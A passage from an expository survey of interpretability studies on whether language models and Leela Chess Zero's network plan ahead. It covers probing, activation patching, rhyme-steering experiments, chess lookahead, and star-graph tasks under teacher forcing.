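Sceptics and their opponents mostly agree that language models hold information about text they haven't written yet. They disagree about what this shows, partly because researchers have used the word "planning" for three different findings:

- The future is readable: a probe can predict a later word from activations at an earlier point.
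- The activations are causal: changing them changes the later word.
- The activations prepare for the later word: they also shape the words in between so that these lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its activations both cause the later word and prepare for it. Several other studies showed only that information about the future could be read from the activations.

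### Counting in twos

Hanna and Ameisen's example is a model that only writes the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on the model's activations just after it writes 4 could predict that it will write 10 three steps later and 100 forty-eight steps later. But the network only needs to hold the number 4 and a rule for adding 2. The probe learned during its own training that 10 comes three steps after the activations for 4, and the network need not represent 10 until it has written 8.

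Interventions can also be misleading in this example. If a researcher replaces the activations for 4 with those for 20, the model will write 22, then 24, then 26. The intervention changes the number three steps ahead, but perhaps only because the model continued from the 22 and 24 it had just written. A causal effect on a later word is evidence of a plan only if some of the effect does not come through the words written in between.

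Maar and colleagues ran a small experiment on singular and plural verbs with the model Gemma 3 27B. One question was how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there", which the model should continue with "are 3". When the researchers added a vector for the answer "1" at the question mark, the model wrote "is" in 93 percent of its answers and "1" in 58 percent. The word "is" alone doesn't explain the "1", because the model never answered "1" when the researchers put "is" in the prompt and left the activations unchanged. The vector must have affected the number in another way. This question was unusually favourable, however. Over the whole test set, steering changed the number in at most 9 percent of answers.

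### What probes have read

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to recover upcoming text from the activations at a single token. The researchers used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the activations at "in" from one layer and inserted them into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then wrote "New York City", those activations must have carried the information. The method worked best when the researchers used, as the unrelated prompt, a string of vectors trained to bring the information out.

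With the trained prompt, the method recovered later tokens more than 48 percent of the time. It also had access to the tokens in between, so it might have predicted "York" from "New" alone. A baseline that made such predictions was right 20.1 percent of the time.

Later tokens could be decoded most accurately where the text was easy to predict. Accuracy for the token after next was 95 percent when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was above 90 percent, and 26 percent when its confidence was below 30 percent. The researchers also tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably raised the overall accuracy. A model that is halfway through a familiar name doesn't need a plan to finish it. Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues did not call their finding planning.

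Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, looked for information about whole upcoming paragraphs in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They took the activations at the break between two paragraphs, before the model had written any of the second. They tried to turn these activations into text and compared the result with the paragraph the model then wrote, checking, for instance, whether the subject and the details matched. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, report that earlier work by Pochinkov and others had already found information about the coming topic at such breaks.

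This information could be a breadcrumb. A model that represents the likely topic can also better predict the first word of the new paragraph.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) draw the boldest conclusion from probes in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes to predict properties of a model's whole answer, such as its length, from the activations that produce the answer's first token. If the predictions were better than trivial, they concluded that the model was planning its response.

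By that standard, the model that counts in twos is planning too. The length of an answer may also be readable from inside the network just because the network represents the kind of question it received, since a request for a list usually gets a longer answer than a request for the capital of France.

### Testing whether a readable animal is causal

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these probing experiments and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories in which the model introduced one of its four most frequent animals, then trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt.

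On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. The score combines how often the probe is right when it names an animal and how many of that animal's stories it finds. Random guesses among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. The probe came close to 0.6 on two of the Qwen-3 models and stayed below 0.5 on the others.

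The researchers then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's activations at the last token into the first, at every layer. The model switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and in most cases kept its original animal. The probe had therefore found information that mostly did not determine the choice.

The models may still have had a plan. The patch changed only the last token of the prompt and left the rest of the first story intact, so they may have had the same information at earlier positions, or they may have worked out a suitable animal again as they wrote. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might be involved and that a researcher would have to change them all.

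They also point out that the words before the animal weren't specific to it. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" ran into the garage, but a cat or a mouse could also have been small and curious. Even if the activations had been causal, there would have been little sign that the model was preparing for a particular animal.

### Does the rhyme come from the last word or the line break?

Rhyming couplets offer a clearer test, because the first line limits how the second can end but gives little information about the words in between. The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. *Where's the Plan?*, by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, examined whether open models also use information at that point.

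Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word that a model would later write. In the largest models of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), these probes did much better at the line break than at the first token after it. The rhyme was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. When writing verse, these models seem to collect information at the line break about how the next line will end.

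To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the line break after it, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines with the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at every layer.

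| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

None of the other ten models reached more than 7 percent at the line break. Each figure comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, but the gap is large. The researchers also found the same pattern in the largest model of each family when they steered with averages over many more lines. The rhyme was readable at the line break in all three of these models but causal there only in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui suggest that in the other two, attention may copy information about the last word to the line break without any later computation using it.

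The high figures for the last word are weak evidence of a plan, because that word is part of the prompt. Replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is almost like rewriting the first line. A model could generate most of its second line without using the rhyme, retrieve the sound from the first line just before the end, and still respond to this intervention.

The line break has no sound of its own, so a causal effect there shows that the network has moved information forward in preparation for something. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced this effect to five attention heads, units that work in parallel and each compute their own attention weights. These heads bring information from the last word to the line break, mostly around layer 30 of 62. When the researchers copied only what these heads carried from the last word, 57 percent of the second lines had the new rhyme, compared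 with 63 percent when they replaced all the line-break activations at the best single layer.

Even so, the information might specify only a sound, such as "ends like *fear*", and not a chosen word. Ma and Rui scored the rhyme at the end of the line and didn't examine the words before it, so their results don't show whether any model prepared for the rhyme.

### Do the words before the rhyme lead up to it?

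Maar and colleagues looked for preparation in the same 23 open models they tested on "a" and "an". They steered the models in the same way, but with vectors that pointed from one rhyme sound to another, such as from "-ing" to "-ight". They computed these vectors from 85 first lines per sound and added each one at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better.

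In almost every model, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. The words before the rhyme often changed too. After a first line that ended in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for preparation, the researchers took a finished second line, removed the first line and the rhyming word, and had the model supply the missing word. The remaining prompt, "And stood for years, enduring every", doesn't show that the next word should rhyme with "brick". If the model still tends to write "trick" or another word with that sound, the words in the line must make that sound more likely. The researchers compared how often this happened with how often other rhyme sounds turned up by chance. All 23 models scored above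 chance, and lines written under steering led to the new sound about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

Topic may explain part of this. First lines that end in "night" or "light" may lead to second lines about stars, and a line about stars may end in "night" even if the model never planned a rhyme. The steering results make this less likely, because the first line in those tests ended in a different sound. But the steering vector came from averages over real lines, so it may have carried some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

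Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in Qwen-3 models. They identified features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, then reversed those for the original sound and strengthened those for a new one. With this steering, the 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time without steering, so the features substantially influenced the ending.

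The researchers then removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the model finish each line while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have completed that line with the rhyme more often than the original one, but the rates were about the same.

However, the words before the rhyme did change. In the larger models, steered lines diverged from the original wording earlier than lines that differed only by random sampling. A representation of the rhyme can therefore change the earlier words without making them fit the rhyme, so a changed word is weaker evidence of planning than a word that leads up to the rhyme.

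Hanna and Ameisen's account of how Qwen-3 finds a rhyme helps explain the lack of preparation. The ending usually has little influence on how the larger models begin the second line. Near the end, features that recognise the approaching line break direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model finds the sound it needs to rhyme with. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and some wrote several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers reversed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20 percent of the time, even on couplets they had rhymed correctly before.

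### A test that also works on code

Rhymes may be a poor guide to other kinds of writing, so Nainani and colleagues proposed two criteria that apply to any text. A feature meets the first, future-token encoding, if a token that the model writes later is among those the feature promotes most. The second, precursor influence, requires that subtracting the feature at an earlier point changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

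If a feature meets both criteria, they call the model's behaviour planning. If a feature promotes the later token but matters only immediately before the model writes it, they call the behaviour improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

They gave "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Gemma-2-2B, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria at any token they checked. Features for the sound and for the compulsion in "had to" seem to have combined late to select "habit". The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. But this is one poem, and their sparse autoencoders covered only part of the network, so they could have missed a plan.

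The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Out of 60 short Python problems that it could solve, Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 unlabeled. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After `sorted(marks`, the model could have closed the bracket and sorted the list in the default way. Instead it wrote a comma and then an instruction containing `x[1]`, which selects the second element. A feature for "1" was already active before the comma, eight tokens before the model wrote that number. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without writing "1", and the program failed its test. The model needed the comma to add the instruction, so writing the comma did prepare for the "1" here.

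Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers traced a feature for the "2" back to the word "find", about 160 tokens earlier. That word is near the start of the prompt, so the model had probably not yet read which number it had to find. The feature was also in the first layer, where little processing has happened, so it may promote "2" for unrelated reasons. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed both criteria even though nine of the ten tokens they promoted most had nothing to do with the task.

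The labels may still reflect a real difference between the problems. The base version of the model, which had no training to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. But the planning problems may just have been harder.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the tests

The four studies of rhyme changed different things and set different standards for success.

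| Study and models | What the researchers changed | What counted as preparation | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues, 23 models of 1B to 32B | One token's activations, by adding the average difference between two rhyme sounds | The second line, shown alone, leads to the rhyme | How often other rhyme sounds turn up | Above the baseline in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 of 0.6B to 14B | Features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line | The steered line leads to the new rhyme more often than the original line does | The original line under the same steering | Little or no preparation |
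| Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Features for one later token | The next token and a token in between change, and the later token disappears | The output without the intervention | None in one poem, but found in 13 of 60 code problems |
| *Where's the Plan?*, 14 models up to 70B | Activations copied from a line with another rhyme | Not tested | Activations from an unrelated sentence, or zeros | Line break causal only in Gemma-3-27B |

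Maar and colleagues' 23 models include Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict with Hanna and Ameisen. The two groups' tests for preparation also measure different things.

Suppose the first line ends in "brick", and steering the model towards "-ain" changes the second line from "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". Gemma 2 9B did favour "sun and rain" when Maar and colleagues steered it this way. Their test gives the model only "And stood for years, enduring sun and". The model will probably complete this with "rain", so the line passes.

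In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering both remain in place. After "sun and", the model again writes "rain". But after "enduring every", it might write "pain", which also has the new sound. Both lines would then lead to the new rhyme equally often, so the test would show no preparation, even though "sun and" leads naturally to "rain".

Hanna and Ameisen's test can miss modest preparation when the steering is strong enough to force the rhyme after almost any words. But Maar and colleagues' test is easy to pass, because a line only has to make the rhyme slightly more likely than chance. The test also doesn't show how early the preparation began. In "bathed in a golden light", the word "golden" might account for most of the effect, and the model could have chosen it just before the end.

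Other evidence from both studies suggests that much of the preparation happens late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that account for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering in four example couplets. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the choice of words only towards the end of the second line. In a few Qwen-3 couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a particular word, such as "night", that were active shortly before the model wrote it. Activating these features in children's stories sometimes produced phrases like "in the night". Both studies are therefore compatible with models that prepare a short phrase for the rhyme but don't organise the whole line around it.

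Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme effectively at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, but they also singled out Gemma 3 27B, using a different method. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and showed almost no effect. Nobody has identified what in the design or training of these Gemma models makes the difference.

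Claude 3.5 Haiku may also differ from the open models in how specifically it plans. Its features at the line break stood for particular words, such as "rabbit", while most of the evidence from open models concerns rhyme sounds. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards "night" over "light", which has the same rhyme sound, they could change the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that larger models may be better at planning a specific word. Their test of finished lines could show whether Claude also prepares more thoroughly. Without the steering, the test needs only the text that a model writes, so anyone can run it on a closed model.

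## Does planning require comparing alternatives?

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a language model can plan a line of verse even if it represents only one possible ending. The search view doesn't count this as planning, because it requires an agent to choose a plan over alternatives based on their consequences. A network that represents only one future may just be making a good prediction based on what usually comes next.

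A chess player who thinks of a knight move, imagines the opponent's reply, sees a strong follow-up and immediately makes the move has looked ahead along a single line. If the player first follows a bishop move to its result and finds the knight move better, they have compared two lines. Comparison isn't always necessary, since a player who finds a forced checkmate can stop looking. In most positions, though, a player can't tell whether a line is good enough without some idea of what else is available.

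Chess is a good test because strong programs can work out the best sequence of moves in many positions, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside a network. Poems are harder to test this way because they have no single correct next line.

### Lookahead in a single pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, uses a neural network to guide a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the search. The network takes one board position and gives each legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. A bot that used a slightly smaller version without search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

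The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares instead of one for each token. It scores a move using only the activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

Each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

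Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. To remove the easy ones, they discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves in that line a probability above 10 percent. They kept only the puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves, and the small network gave the opponent's reply, a probability of at least 50 percent. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

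For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the small network. Such a change should affect a network that looks ahead much more than one that relies on simple features of the position. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

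They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most important of the other squares in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent. That comparison excludes two squares that matter for obvious reasons, the altered square and the landing square of the first move, where the network reads off that move's score.

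One attention head in layer 12 carries part of the information, often from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight connecting those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

The network also seems to compute the consequences of the third move. Some of its attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece, for example by connecting a square to those a rook could reach from it. In puzzles with longer lines of play, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the type of piece that would land on the third move's square and blocked the information leaving that square through them. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types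 of piece had little effect.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third move, given that of the first. It was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network. The accuracy was high partly because the researchers chose puzzles that had a single clear best line and that Leela had solved.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their puzzle selection favoured sacrifices, which are probably hard for the small network. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, up from 47 percent before selection. The effects were noticeably weaker in the other 17 percent, where zeroing the single attention weight had less effect than zeroing the head's other weights together.

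These experiments are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in a particular kind of position. However, they examine only the winning line, and the researchers say they did not test whether Leela compares it with other lines.

### Two lines at once

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined the same network on longer lines and on positions with two plausible moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice of first move in most groups of puzzles. Patching the landing square of the seventh move had only a small effect, and a probe decoded that move only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network. Seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent, therefore seem to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

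The effect was largest when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It was smallest when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to, as in a recapture. Cruz found the same ranking of these cases for the third and fifth moves, and roughly the same for the seventh. The network may therefore reuse one mechanism at different depths, as a search does, though a general pattern that applies at several depths could also explain this.

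To look for evidence that Leela compares moves, Cruz searched more than 4 million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. Each move also had to lead to a reply and a follow-up that Leela clearly favoured. Cruz excluded puzzles in which any of the best lines ended in checkmate, because Leela seems to process checkmates differently. Only 609 puzzles qualified.

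When Cruz patched the landing square of the third move in either of the two lines, Leela often became more likely to play the first move of the other. Leela apparently had information about how both lines would continue, and favored a line less when patching disrupted the information about that line.

Part of this result arises because the probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1. Anything that makes B less likely therefore makes the other moves more likely, even if no part of the network compares A directly with B. The attention head in layer 12 seemed to carry information from the third move to the first separately within each line.

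AlphaZero evaluates moves separately during its search and then plays the one with the most visits. So if Leela's network evaluates two lines separately and its output favours the better one, that should be enough of a comparison for the search view. But patching a square changes all the information there, so we can't tell whether the patch removed an estimate of how well a move would turn out or just a feature that makes the move look good.

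The evidence is also limited. The effect varied between types of puzzle, and the four groups with detailed results contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines, but says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Leela can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at an earlier layer but not at the end. Using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, almost half of which had a best line that ended in checkmate.

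The lookahead still seemed to work. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read that move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that Leela solved. In one forgotten puzzle, Leela gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 percent. Setting the single attention weight in layer 12 to zero reduced this to 1.0 percent, so the lookahead was still supporting the right move, but too weakly for Leela to choose it.

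The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these puzzles, and in 68 percent Leela chose a quiet move instead of the winning one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. They tested this by steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

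This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but the steering may have done more than let the network play solutions it had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Steering Leela towards bolder play may help with puzzles in general, because their solutions are often sacrifices. With steering, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

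A chess player may calculate that a sacrifice wins, but lose their nerve and play a safe move. We would usually say this player had a plan and didn't follow it. Decision-time planning also requires the predicted consequences to determine the choice. By that definition, Leela looks ahead in a forgotten puzzle but does not plan the move it plays. In the puzzles it solves, the same lookahead helps select the move, so its failures on other puzzles don't show that it never plans.

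An ordinary tree search can also favour a familiar move over a better one if it stops after a few simulations. When Sandmann and colleagues turned Leela's search back on, the search recovered the solutions to forgotten puzzles if it had enough time.

Leela's network also has an output that estimates the chances of winning from a position. The researchers applied it to the positions after the winning move and after the move Leela had chosen. The estimate was better for the winning move in 97 percent of forgotten puzzles. An agent that used the same network but tried both moves on an internal board and compared the estimates would therefore have avoided nearly all of these mistakes.

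### Did Leela learn to search, or learn what search returns?

Leela's developers trained this version of the network on the results of tree searches by an earlier version. For each position, the network learned to match the share of the search's visits that went to each available move. If 600 of a search's 800 visits went to the knight move and 200 to the bishop move, the network should give them probabilities of 75 and 25 percent.

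These numbers show which move the search preferred, but not the replies and follow-ups it examined. A network could match them by learning to look ahead, or by learning to recognise the kinds of move that searches tend to favour. We can call the second option compiled search, because training stores the benefit of many past searches in the weights and the network doesn't have to search when it chooses a move. MuZero's good performance in Atari games with almost no search raised the same possibility.

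The experiments on Leela count against the simplest form of compiled search, in which the network recognises a position and retrieves a move. Such a network would not need to represent the third move or work out what the piece could do from its new square. A more complex pattern, such as "Sacrifice the knight on g6 if the rook can reach h4", is harder to rule out, because a network that used it would also depend on information at h4, even though the rule is about the current board.

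Unfamiliar positions provide further evidence, because a stored pattern should be less reliable in positions unlike those in training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles and found that the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average, so a network that reproduced the search perfectly would have solved them. They think these positions most likely never occurred in training, yet Leela's lookahead still found the right line in many of them. Leela seems to have learned some lookahead that carries over to new positions, along with general preferences that sometimes override it.

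The limit at about seven moves doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because a network that searches and one that stores patterns would both do worse on long lines. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. Success without retraining would be impressive if the network received the new rules as input. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a network could search properly with the old rules and still choose the wrong move.

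A more direct test would change how the network evaluates the end of a line without changing which moves it represents. Suppose a researcher found activations that represent "this line wins a rook" and replaced them with activations for "this line loses the queen". If the network then switched to another move in many unrelated positions, its choice would depend on a predicted outcome. A network that only matched patterns might have no separate representation of the outcome to replace.

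### Unchosen answers in language models

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that a language model can represent two possible endings for a line at once, but they don't show that it estimates how good the line would be with each ending. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives more systematically in *Internal Planning in Language Models* by training small language models on problems with two correct answers.

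Each problem was a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Every problem contained two correct paths and a decoy of the same length that started at point 1 but never reached point 2. The paths shared none of the points in between. After the model wrote one correct path, the researchers could check whether its earlier activations had also carried information about the other correct path.

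They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values that A and B can take. If A and B are independent, p(a,b) equals p(a)p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. Now suppose A and B are two fair coins that always land the same way. Each of the two possible pairs has probability 0.5, while p(a)p(b) is 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the total is 1 bit, so seeing one coin is enough to know how the other landed.

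The formula requires counts of how often each pair of values occurs, but activations almost never repeat exactly. In the problems with shorter paths, the model produced about 590,000 numbers before it began its answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained another network to summarise each set of activations with one of 256 codes. They coded the paths in a similar way and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. The codes omit most of the detail, so they compare amounts of information within an experiment and don't treat any single amount as a measure of planning.

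The table shows the information about the correct path that the model hadn't written, divided by the information about the decoy, for problems that the model solved. It includes results for models that learned to predict only the next token and for models that learned to predict several at once.

| Points between start and goal | Training | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
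| 2 | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 2 | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 4 | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 4 | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the activations carried more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. This is evidence that the models represent something about an answer they don't give.

A process simpler than tracing both paths might explain much of the result. Only the two correct paths contain a point connected directly to the goal. A model that identifies both points has information about both answers before following either path. This information would reveal one of the two unknown points on each shorter path but only one of four on each longer path, which may be why the ratio is so much lower for the longer paths.

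Another result from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fits this explanation. They measured how much information the activations before the answer carried about the model's state at each later step. In sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. But on the shorter paths, the activations carried more information about the point next to the goal than about the point before that. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal, which a model could begin to do without comparing complete paths.

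The two paths are equally long and equally correct, so even tracing both in full would give a model no basis for choosing between them. The task can therefore show that a model represents an alternative, but not that it chooses between alternatives by their consequences. Measuring mutual information also can't show whether the information about the unused path affects the answer.

A harder version of the task could test both points. If the model had to find the shorter of two paths, it would need some information about their relative lengths. Researchers could then patch the activations so that the longer path appeared shorter, and check whether the model switched to it.

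## Does the training method decide whether planning is learned?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models did better on the longer paths when trained to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. In *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) argue more broadly that next-token prediction causes language models' poor long-term planning.

The usual argument contrasts teacher forcing with reinforcement learning, in which an agent experiences the results of its own choices. If the agent in the two-door room takes the left door, it gets a low return, and training can make that choice less likely. With teacher forcing, a language model never continues from its own mistakes during training. Teacher forcing can favor pre-caching, but it gives the model no credit for choosing a word that leads to a better text.

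This argument is about what training rewards. A network may fail to learn planning even when its training rewards it, or may learn planning from training that rewards something else, so we also need to look at what trained networks do.

### One hard choice followed by easy ones

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, tested next-token prediction on a puzzle that looks very easy. Several paths leave one node of a graph and never meet again. The model receives the connections in random order, the starting node and the last node of one path, and has to write out that path. Here is a small star graph of this kind:

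```
      → 12 → 7  → 30
  5   → 8  → 41 → 16   (goal)
      → 23 → 2  → 19
```

The correct answer is 5, 8, 41, 16. The easiest way to find it is to start at the goal. Only 41 leads to 16, and only 8 leads to 41, so the first step from 5 must be to 8.

With teacher forcing, the model makes each prediction after seeing the correct answer up to that point:

| Answer so far | Correct next node | What the model needs to do |
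|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | Work back from 16 through 41 |
| 5, 8 | 41 | Find the only connection that leaves 8 |
| 5, 8, 41 | 16 | Find the only connection that leaves 41 |

Only the first prediction requires lookahead. Teacher forcing gives the model the 8 before the second prediction, even if the model would have chosen 12. The model can then complete the path by looking up one connection at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

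The training loss still penalises a model for getting the first step wrong. If it guesses evenly among the three paths, its loss is −log(1/3), or about 1.1, on the first node and almost zero on the others. Looking ahead would reduce that loss, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training no longer helps the model learn how. The model could have learned the backward route from the later nodes, but once the shortcut predicts them, they provide no further training signal. That leaves only the error on the first node, which doesn't reward partial progress, because a network that gets all but one of the backward steps right still arrives at the wrong node. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, training would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000 with almost nothing to guide it.

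The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a network that reads a sequence with a fixed-size memory instead of attention, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models learned to answer the training problems perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than guessing, answering about 50 percent correctly when the graph had two paths and 20 percent when it had five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

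### The fault is in the training signal

Critics of language models often argue instead that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens has an 87 percent chance of containing an error. That would be a failure to carry out a plan, but the star-graph models fail at the first choice, before errors can accumulate.

Writing one token at a time doesn't make the task impossible either, because the probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model would solve the example above if it gave 8 a probability of 1 after "5". Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore blame teacher forcing, but only for tasks in which a model has to work out a later token before an earlier one.

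Two changes to the training support their explanation. In the first, the models learned to write the path backwards, as 16, 41, 8, 5. This made every step a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task with ordinary next-token prediction. In the second, the researchers replaced the revealed answer with copies of a meaningless token, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This removed the shortcut but made training much harder, and it worked only on some of the easier graphs. When it worked, the models learned the later nodes first, as expected if they were working back from the goal.

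Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found that models that had to predict only the first node also failed, although they had no later nodes to learn by a shortcut. The easy predictions therefore don't directly interfere with the hard one. This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's account if models fail because they lose the chance to learn from the later nodes, but it leaves open why the goal alone isn't enough to learn from.

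Teacher forcing doesn't always prevent a model from learning the first step, and whether it does depends partly on the input format. When Frydenlund put the start and goal before the graph and kept each path's connections together and in order, teacher forcing succeeded in all 11 training runs at every size from two to five paths. With the connections shuffled again, every run failed. However, in the format that worked, the correct first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list, so a model could find it without tracing the path.

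*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) later presented several ways for standard language models to solve the task. Frydenlund attributes the original failure to excess supervision, and thinks the task is hard because it is so small. It contains a single choice, so a model can't learn it in parts.

That makes it risky to generalise from star graphs to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels pose the same problem. An author may have to decide on a character's backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve. A model that sees the backstory during training could learn to write the resolution without learning to prepare for it. They didn't test this. Prose may also offer many smaller choices from which a model can learn to look ahead.

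### Predicting further into the future

In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several later tokens from the same point in a text. If x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, the loss at that point is

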